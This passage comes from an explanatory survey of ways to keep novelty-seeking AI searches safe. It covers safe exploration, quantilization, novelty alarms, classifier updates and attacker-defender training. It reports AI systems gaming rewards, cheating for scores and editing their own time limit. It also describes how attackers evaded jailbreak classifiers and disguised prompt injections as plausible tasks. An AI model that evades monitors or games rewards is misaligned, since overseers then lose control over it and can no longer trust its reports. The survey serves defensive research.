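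The archive can make this worse. If the program doesn't archive rejected candidates, the forbidden region stays empty, so the first harmful candidate there to pass the test gets a high novelty score. Archiving the rejected candidates too would remove this bonus.

### Expanding a safe region step by step

When a single bad trial would do too much damage, the search has to predict which candidates are safe before running them. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a distance ε of behavior known to be safe. They also suggest limiting how much each new result may differ from the last. This second limit is weaker, because a search that moves one unit at a time can end up 100 units away after 100 steps. A fixed distance from the starting point prevents that, but it also stops the search from ever exploring beyond that distance.

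Safe Bayesian optimization is a compromise that lets the safe region grow as evidence comes in. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, tunes the settings of a machine whose response to them is unknown. As *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes this family of methods, the program starts with some settings that are known to be safe and a threshold that the measured outcome must stay above. It then repeats four steps:

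1. It uses the measurements so far to calculate a range of plausible outcomes for each setting.
2. It marks a setting as safe if even the worst plausible outcome there is above the threshold.
3. Among the safe settings, it looks for those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe region.
4. It tries one of these, usually the one it is least certain about, and adds the result to its measurements.

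This works only if similar settings have similar outcomes. The simplest version of that assumption, called Lipschitz continuity, is

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L × |a − b|

where f(a) is the outcome at setting a, and L limits how fast the outcome can change.

Suppose a robot has one adjustable setting, and the outcome is the distance by which it clears a wall. At setting 5 it clears the wall by 20 centimeters. If L is 4, the clearance can drop by at most 4 centimeters per unit, so the program can go as far as setting 10 without the clearance falling below zero. At 10 it measures 12 centimeters, which lets it go to 13. At 13 it measures 4 centimeters, so it can go only to 14.

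If the designers had wrongly assumed that L was 2, the program could have jumped from 5 to 15, where the robot might hit the wall. If they had assumed that L was 10, its first step could have gone no further than 7.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies the method to robots, proves that every trial is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. It also proves that the program eventually explores all the safe region it can reach. But the program can't reach safe settings on the far side of a dangerous gap, however good they are.

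Besides a value for L, the proof requires a limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is, loosely, larger for functions that bend more sharply. In practice this limit is hard to set, and *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that an algorithm using a guessed limit has no formal guarantee. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that a limit that is too high makes the search overcautious, while one that is too low may make it unsafe.

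*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found that implementations typically use shortcuts that invalidate the guarantee. It proposes an algorithm that relies on L and needs no limit on the norm. In its experiments, the algorithm was safe and performed better than the leading method on several kinds of function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as they depend on the norm.

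*PACSBO* and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* estimate the norm from data instead. That is less arbitrary than guessing, but the data come from settings the program has already tried, and the function may be rougher elsewhere.

Novelty search is hard to combine with any of these methods. As Doncieux and colleagues found, it favors lineages whose behavior changes a lot after small mutations, so it can select against the smoothness that the guarantee requires. Language is also a difficult case, because a tiny edit, such as deleting the word "not", can reverse an instruction.

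### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models often use a looser limit on distance, a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. A similar penalty kept the curious red-teaming attackers' prompts readable. When used for safety, the penalty is meant to keep the model close to an imitation of people, which should stop it from doing things people would never do.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail in unfamiliar situations. Their argument concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every program that might explain people's behavior and gives more weight to shorter ones. One such program always imitates people. Another imitates them until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs make the same predictions until that happens, so no amount of data from before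 the event is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose the second program is 50 bits longer than the first. The imitator then gives it about 2⁻⁵⁰ times as much weight, so the total KL penalty for switching to the second program's behavior is only about 50 bits, however long the agent continues. Over 10,000 actions, that averages 0.005 bits per action. A limit strict enough to prevent the switch would also prevent most useful learning.

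Real language models are not ideal imitators. Cohen and colleagues trained one with a KL penalty and found that it exploited the fact that the base model still assigns some probability to simple behavior. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and think current systems are too weak to show the full failure. The proof is more worrying for a search for novel strategies than for one that repeats familiar tasks, because the penalty is weakest in unprecedented situations.

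Their alternative is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this solves the problem, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, so they could not test it. A search for novelty would presumably also ask for help very often.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reaches a compatible conclusion from practical work. Reward signals become unreliable in regions with little data, so developers need to both limit how far a model may move and make the reward more reliable.

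### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for limiting how hard a system optimizes, which she called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. The designer chooses a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how likely each one is. The system ranks these actions by its own objective and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

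Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the lower-ranked actions makes the remaining ones at most 1/q times as likely, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If c(a) is the cost of an action and is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

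With q = 0.01 and expected damage of 0.001 under the trusted distribution, the limit on the quantilizer's expected damage is 0.1. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely actions, one of which does damage of 10 and the rest none. The average damage is 10/10,000 = 0.001. If the damaging action scores highest, a maximizer takes it every time and does damage of 10. A quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring actions, so it takes the damaging one 1 time in 100, for expected damage of 0.1.

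The designer doesn't need to know which action is the damaging one. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* considers this the important part. If you can describe a safe policy but know nothing about the harm from each action except that it is never negative, quantilization gives the best possible guarantee. The commenter also compares it to the common language-model technique of generating N answers and keeping the best. An answer can win only if it is among the N, so this technique makes any answer at most N times as likely as it would be if the model generated only one.

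The same inequality limits novelty. If people take an action one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most one time in 10 million, even if the action is a brilliant discovery. The quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability in the trusted distribution.

Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee requires a limit on the hidden benefits of actions, meaning benefits that the objective leaves out. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half, even though the average hidden effect across all trusted actions is zero. If hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

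Repeated decisions are also a problem. If a system quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but makes it harder for the system to respond to what happens along the way.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, using recorded human play as the trusted distribution.

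| Task | What the reward measured | What the maximizer did | Quantilizer compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car was | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | How far the robot leaned forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball where it bounced forever | Somewhat worse |

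The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks but clearly beat plain imitation on only one. Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee, so the theory did not predict where the method would help most. A small q also leaves little data. The top 1 percent of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilization would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure, because it weakens all of a system's planning. That seems right for systems built for discovery. A small q might still suit routine work, where people already know many good ways to do the job.

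### Choosing which novelty counts

The methods above limit how far a search may go. A designer can also change what counts as new by choosing a different descriptor, but it is hard to decide which differences matter. For example, a search could rearrange silverware forever, with every arrangement counting as new.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give this decision to a language model in *OMNI*. They argue that handwritten measures of novelty always seem to end up rewarding something trivial, while language models have learned from their training text what people find interesting. Their program keeps a list of tasks for an agent to practice and favors those on which its success rate is changing. It then describes the agent's current abilities to the language model and asks which tasks would be interesting to learn next. For tasks the model labels boring, the program multiplies the chance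 of selection by 0.001.

The experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*, with 15 interesting tasks such as collecting wood. It also included 90 boring variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that were impossible for the agent. The table shows medians from ten runs.

| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on possible tasks, % |
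|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 42 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 56 |

The filter helped the agent learn more of the boring tasks too, presumably because they build on the interesting ones. The language model did almost as well as a perfect filter and also recognized boring tasks that combined or reworded others. But the researchers decided in advance what counted as boring, so these tests don't show how well the model would judge unfamiliar tasks.

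This filter selects tasks for interest rather than safety, and a dangerous discovery can be very interesting. A factor of 0.001 would also be too weak for a real hazard. If all 105 possible tasks were otherwise equally likely, the boring ones would still make up about 0.6 percent of the agent's practice. That hardly matters if the agent is collecting wood, but if those tasks were forbidden, a million rounds of practice would include about 6,000 attempts at them. A safety filter would need a factor of zero, and a mistaken zero would permanently remove a useful task.

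The filter also chooses tasks but doesn't control how the agent performs them, so an agent with an acceptable task can still find an unacceptable way to do it.

### The selective-discovery benchmark

These methods would be easier to compare if researchers tested them on the same problem. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed such a problem in 2020, called selective discovery. The search receives lists of wanted and unwanted niches, and must find high-scoring solutions for all the wanted niches without ever finding one for an unwanted niche. They based the proposal on an earlier program that used MAP-Elites to evolve images, with a niche for each category an image classifier could recognize. In one test, the search might have to produce convincing images of dogs without producing any convincing images of wolves.

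This is difficult because the best route to a wanted niche may lead through an unwanted one. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a search could use the meanings of the categories to avoid unwanted niches, for example by developing dogs from cats rather than from anything resembling a wolf. They also propose a simpler problem for robots, in which the search must find as many new behaviors as possible without ever testing one that crashes the robot into a wall.

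Minimal criteria novelty search would probably fail in the robot version, because it finds out which behaviors cause crashes by running them. Safe Bayesian optimization suits that version better, as long as the distance to the wall changes smoothly with the robot's settings.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the benchmark. Six years later, Sheth and colleagues still list safety benchmarks for open-ended systems as work to be done and don't mention any results from this one.

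One way around the problem is to run the search in a simulation, where a crash does no damage. People can then decide which results to use in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term failures to come from this last step, because no simulation is completely accurate. They suggest studying it with two simulations, a crude one for the search and a more accurate one to stand in for the real world.

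### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues believe that no restriction can avoid a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, which they call the impossible triangle. They say both that a system can't maximize all three at once and that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

The second version is false as a general rule. The AI Scientist could edit its own time limit. A developer who bought faster computers and stopped the system from editing the limit would make it faster and safer without making its ideas less original. Most real systems have flaws like this, so they can improve in one respect without getting worse in another.

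The first version is more plausible. If a reviewer can check 100 familiar designs a day, and unfamiliar ones take longer, then a faster or more novel search leaves less time to review each design carefully. But a second reviewer or a better tool would allow more speed, novelty and careful review at once.

Sheth and colleagues draw their evidence from OpenClaw. Within 60 days of its launch, the agent reportedly had more than 300,000 users and its community had published over 5,400 add-on skills, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection. These figures show that a fast-growing collection of software had security problems, but not that speed or novelty caused them, because there is no slower or less original collection to compare it with. Sheth and colleagues therefore argue that the trade-off exists but don't demonstrate it. To test it, researchers could keep the safeguards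 fixed, vary the speed and the novelty reward separately, and count the harmful results.

Quantilization contains an exact trade-off between novelty and safety. The factor 1/q limits both how much more often the system may take a rare action and how much the expected harm may rise, so a designer who relaxes one limit relaxes the other. But this follows from assuming that the designer can't tell which actions are harmful. A designer who could identify the worst actions could remove them from the trusted distribution and then use a smaller q with the same limit on expected harm.

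## Extending safeguards as new behavior appears

A designer who doesn't want to restrict a search can extend the safeguard instead. This rules out fewer good ideas, but people then have to notice new behavior, judge it and act before it does much harm.

### Using novelty as an alarm

Developers can use a novelty score to choose which behavior to review. The system runs as before, except that behavior unlike anything in the record goes to a stronger check or a person before the system keeps it or acts on it.

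*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes such an alarm at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company whose classifier screens conversations with language models. A program scores each conversation's novelty by comparing it with the 10 most similar conversations in the classifier's training data. It keeps conversations that score higher than 99 percent of the training conversations score against one another, and groups similar ones. Once a group has 30 members, security staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. The program recalculates the threshold after each update, so a category the classifier has learned stops setting off the alarm.

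If traffic resembles the training data, a threshold like this flags about 1 percent of it. For a system that produces 10,000 behaviors a day, that means 100 reviews. With capacity for only 60, the backlog grows by 40 a day. After 30 days, 1,200 behaviors are waiting, and a newly flagged one has to wait 20 days for its turn. In general, with N behaviors a day, a flagged share f and capacity for C reviews,

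daily growth of the backlog = N × f − C

The operators can stop the growth by changing any of the three numbers. They can slow the search to 6,000 behaviors a day, which gives up 40 percent of its output, most of it harmless. They can raise the threshold until it flags only 0.6 percent, but if harm is as common among the 40 dropped cases as among the other 60, reviewers will miss 40 percent of the harm they would otherwise have seen. This option is tempting because the loss isn't visible. Finally, they can find a way to review 100 cases a day.

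Sheth and colleagues propose doing the last of these in layers, with monitors that use little compute screening everything and passing suspicious cases to better ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a system like this at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its first classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10 percent to a second one that uses three times as much compute. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the pair uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, less than half of what running the better classifier on everything would take. But the second classifier never checks the exchanges that the first one lets through. Experts found ways to break this version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

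Sangfor's grouping also saves labor, since one decision can settle 30 similar cases. But it means that no person reviews a harm that occurs only once or twice.

A search that rewards novelty would trigger such an alarm much more often than ordinary traffic does, because it keeps the behavior that the alarm flags. Reviewers could reduce their workload by adding approved behaviors to the record, so that closely similar ones pass without another review.

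### What the alarm misses

An alarm responds only to the features it measures. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier trained to flag prompts that are far from both known safe prompts and known unsafe ones. It caught 95.5 percent of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8 percent of its alarms were correct. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six threats from real traffic, it flagged no examples of misinformation about territorial sovereignty or misinformation that could lead to physical harm, and only 20 to 60 percent of the examples of the other four threats. Ming and colleagues explain the two complete misses by noting that those threats were new in content but used ordinary wording. They were testing a competitor to their own system, but their explanation is plausible because Yang, Fu and colleagues had built the classifier to detect attacks with an unusual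 form.

False alarms are a problem even when the features are right. If one behavior in 10,000 is harmful and the alarm catches it, the 100 daily reviews will contain one harmful case and 99 harmless ones. After approving so many harmless cases, a reviewer may check the next one less carefully.

An alarm can also miss a harmful plan if every step is familiar. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. The originals openly demanded a harmful action. The new versions made that action part of a plausible task, so the agent took several reasonable steps first. The attacker's goal and the tool involved stayed the same, but the success rate rose from 8 to 54 percent against one defense, and from 6 to 21 percent and 15 to 33 percent against two others. These defenses were not all novelty alarms, but an alarm that scored each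 step separately would have the same difficulty.

Judging longer stretches of behavior may help. Anthropic's earlier classifiers judged prompts and replies separately, and attackers got past them by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or having the model reply in coded language. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. The new rate is less than half the old one, but the difference could be due to chance because testers found only two weaknesses. Longer stretches have more features, so more stretches will look unlike anything in the record, and reviewers will get more false alarms.

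### Updating a safeguard after it fails

Once people have found a failure, they can use it to retrain the safeguard. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when the safeguard stays fixed instead. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. The detector missed 0.2 percent of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. In this case, many people were searching for jailbreaks and sharing the ones that worked.

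Retraining the detector every week cut its miss rate from 4 to 0.3 percent, with false alarms on 0.1 percent of harmless prompts. This required no new human labels because the detector trained on its own labels for the latest prompts. The method works only while new attacks resemble recent ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. It may label a completely new attack harmless and then train on that incorrect label.

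For such attacks, Piet and colleagues added a monitor that tests what a prompt does. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it, attaches it to other harmful questions, and checks whether a language model answers them. The monitor found some unfamiliar attacks that the weekly detector had missed. But its false alarm rate was 1 percent, so at 10,000 prompts a day, false alarms alone would lead to about 100 reviews. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector, so their results may be too optimistic for a determined attacker.

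An update can generalize from very few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave defenses one successful example of each of several attack strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and the researchers trained a classifier on them. This cut the attacks' success rate more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for variants the classifier hadn't seen, such as a request in Morse code instead of another cipher. Without the imitations, about 12 percent of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with 1.3 percent with them.

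The researchers chose the variants in advance, so no attacker was searching for weaknesses in the updated classifier. KataGo's repeated defenses were much less effective against an attacker that did search for weaknesses.

Updates don't have to make a classifier refuse more harmless requests. In Peng and colleagues' tests, these refusals rose only slightly. At Sangfor, they fell sharply on the two threats for which Ming and colleagues give detailed figures.

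| Threat | Version | Harmful requests caught, % | Harmless requests blocked, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Original classifier | 42.6 | 17.8 |
| | Updated classifier | 98.9 | 1.5 |
| Attacks framed as role play | Original classifier | 97.4 | 66.9 |
| | Updated classifier | 97.7 | 1.7 |

The original classifier caught nearly all the role-play attacks, but only because it blocked most role play. The training data for each update therefore include harmless requests, such as questions about how to discourage gambling, that closely resemble harmful ones. The company retrains the classifier from scratch each time on all the data collected so far, to keep it from losing what it learned earlier. After six updates, the classifier did better than the original on five of six public tests of general ability and slightly worse on the other.

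Anthropic also reduced refusals when it rebuilt its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the latest version flags 0.05 percent of real traffic, while an earlier generation refused 0.38 percent. The improvement came from a new design as well as new examples.

Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026 without handing them back to engineers. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing the training examples handled poorly. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. These times don't include the period before staff begin to confirm the threat. If a threat goes unnoticed for 30 days, cutting the repair time from 65 hours to 16 reduces the total exposure by only about 6 percent. In that case, faster detection would help far more than faster retraining.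 Sangfor's staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, and the main results don't show how many threats the novelty alarm found first.

### Overseers that learn alongside the search

Some researchers want oversight to improve along with the system being overseen. Sheth and colleagues suggest specialized overseers that evolve with an open-ended system and may be open-ended themselves. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) also calls for safety limits that people keep reassessing as an agent improves. These are proposals, and the experiments so far mostly test a simpler setup in which an attacker and a defender train against each other.

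In Yang and colleagues' CoDeL system, an attacker looks for places to plant hidden instructions in an agent's work. The attacker favors methods that have succeeded, especially those the agent was slow to notice, but it also gets a bonus for trying methods it has rarely used. The agent is the defender and learns to ignore the instructions and finish its task. The researchers also ran the training with one side frozen to see what each side contributes.

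| Which side learns | Successful attacks at the start, % | Successful attacks at the end, % |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 27.3 | 66.2 |
| Defender only | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Both | 29.4 | 3.2 |

The first row directly measures drift against a fixed safeguard, and the last row shows that updating the safeguard can reverse it. Training only the defender appears to work best because the defender had learned a fixed list of attacks. On a standard test, a defender trained that way let through 9.7 percent of attacks, compared with 4.2 percent for one trained against an attacker that kept learning. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of novelty, because the attacker was rewarded mainly for success.

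A low attack success rate at the end of training may also mean that the attacker has stopped finding new attacks. *DARWIN* (2026) tested defenders from two earlier systems that had trained attackers and defenders together. Its own attacker beat each of them more than 92 percent of the time.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) offers a theoretical reason to train attacker and defender together. One language model plays both roles, and a reward model scores each reply. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains, and the defender can always refuse, which scores zero. At a Nash equilibrium, no prompt can lead to a reply that scores below zero. If one did, the attacker would do best by using such a prompt, and the defender could then do better by refusing it, so play would not be at equilibrium.

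The proof guarantees only that responses score as safe under the reward model, so a harm that the reward model misses can survive at the equilibrium. The researchers acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice. Still, their defenders were safer than ones trained on a fixed set of attacks. Attackers facing a fixed defender ended up returning to a few themes, while the researchers' attackers produced prompts that were about 18 percent more varied.

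Using a separate supervisor is closer to the original proposal. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor to each of two systems in which language models invent tasks and learn by solving them. The supervisor, another language model, comments on the tasks, the reasoning and the results, and a summary of its comments is added to the instructions for the next round. In the best case, the model trained with the supervisor resisted the temptation to cheat for a higher score 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 43.9 percent for a model trained with a fixed set of written instructions. In a smaller version of the same system, the figure was 53.7 percent with the supervisor and 39.0 percent with the fixed instructions, both below the 56.1 percent the model had scored before this training. In the other system, the supervisor improved on the fixed instructions by only 2 to 5 percentage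 points.

Low to moderate frequency of review by the supervisor brought most of the benefit. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a related reduction in oversight in simulated tasks, where an agent learned when to ask for review while an overseer learned when to step in. In every run, the agent asked in at least 97.9 percent of risky situations. In safe ones, the rates of asking and intervening both began at around 40 to 50 percent and typically fell below 10 percent. But the rewards reflected whether a situation was safe, which people don't know when they first meet a new strategy.

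The supervisor in ANCHOR was a fixed model, and the overseer in *The Oversight Game* learned on a given set of tasks. Neither experiment tested an overseer that learns alongside a search for new strategies. Such an overseer would need some information from outside itself and the search, or the two could develop a shared blind spot, much as KataGo developed one by playing against itself.

### Broad standards instead of detailed rules

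Legislators can't amend a law every week, so they sometimes write it broadly enough to cover conduct nobody has thought of yet. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow describes the choice between a rule and a standard as one of timing. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles what is allowed before people act, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of that decision to a court afterward.

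A rule takes more work to write than a standard because someone has to work out the answers in advance, but it takes less work to apply because those answers don't have to be worked out in each case. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and 1 hour per case to apply, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and 10 hours per case. For n cases, the rule takes 1,000 + n hours and the standard takes 100 + 10n, so the totals are equal at 100 cases. If a strategy turns up only 5 times, the standard takes 150 hours and the rule takes 1,005, but at 10,000 cases the standard takes about nine times as long as the rule.

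This favors standards for strategies that are still rare and rules for those that have become common. A court's decision under a standard can also serve as a rule for later cases. Kaplow warns against assuming that rules must be crude, because a rule can be as detailed as anything a court would consider. But the rule's writers can include that detail only if they can foresee the relevant cases, which is hard with new strategies.

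Tax law uses standards to counter avoidance. Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 lets the authorities cancel the tax advantage of an arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. A 2010 US law wrote an older court doctrine into the tax code. Where that doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Under a similar test in banking, the treatment of a liquidity guarantee would have depended on whether it changed who bore a conduit's losses, rather than on what the contract called it.

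It is hard to establish how much avoidance such rules prevent, because a low number of cases could mean that the rule deters everyone or that nobody enforces it. A standard also leaves honest taxpayers less certain of what they may do, which is partly why Britain's test is so demanding. And it can't close a gap that authorities have chosen to leave open, as US regulators did with conduits in 2004.

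Another approach is to regulate an activity the same way no matter who does it. This removes the advantage of moving the activity to a different type of firm, which was one cause of the growth of shadow banking. For example, US rules that require mortgage lenders to check whether borrowers can repay apply to both banks and nonbanks. But capital requirements still fell mainly on banks, so an incentive to move remained. Regulating activities also leads to disputes over how to define them. Under the conduit rules, credit guarantees and liquidity guarantees counted as different activities even though they protected investors in nearly the same way. A firm can also fail from a combination of activities that are each safe alone, so supervisors still need to look at whole firms.

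Regulatory sandboxes let firms try new products under supervision before the usual rules fully apply. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the first in 2016. A test in that sandbox normally lasts three to six months and has enough customers to produce useful data, and the firm must tell those customers about the test and any compensation, according to *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci, 2018). By the early 2020s, more than 70 jurisdictions had sandboxes, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). The EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI systems. Companies join voluntarily and remain liable for harm during real-world tests.

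A sandbox could reveal a gap in the rules while few customers are exposed to it. But a firm that profits from a gap has little reason to show it to a regulator, so the firms most likely to avoid rules probably will not volunteer. The available evidence does not settle whether sandboxes reduce avoidance. Fenwick and colleagues report preliminary signs that places with more proactive regulation of financial technology attract more investment, but investors may value clear guidance, lighter rules, or both.

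Standards could take less work to apply if language models judged whether behavior met them. Anthropic already trains its classifiers on examples generated from a written constitution, a set of principles about what is harmful. But once training ends, such a classifier gives nearly the same output for the same input every time. A search that can query it often enough can find where it fails, just as it could with a detailed rule. A broad standard therefore needs both broad wording and a judge that can revise its decisions.

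### Knowledge and speed

The four approaches need different knowledge in advance and respond at different times.

| Approach | What people need to know in advance | When it responds |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty alarm | What familiar behavior looks like and which features matter | When the behavior first appears, plus any wait for review |
| Updating from failures | How to recognize a failure once they see one | Within hours or days of confirming it |
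| Learning attacker and defender | How to score harm automatically | During training, for failures the attacker finds |
| Broad standard | What the rule is meant to protect | It applies from the start, but a ruling may take years |

An alarm is the only one of the four that can work before anyone has decided what counts as harm, because it only detects unfamiliar behavior. Someone still has to judge whether the behavior it flags is harmful. A standard requires the least knowledge about future strategies but relies most on the judgment of whoever applies it.

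The timing of safeguards matters most when a single failure could do great damage. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid updating may not be enough in such cases, because it begins only after an attack has worked. A court ruling comes even later, although the threat of one may deter people who expect to be caught. To stop the first harmful act, operators need an alarm that holds unfamiliar behavior until someone has reviewed it, or a defender already trained on something similar. Holding behavior for review is safe only if the system waits for the review to finish. If it acts sooner, people working through the backlog of 1,200 cases will be reviewing actions it has already taken.
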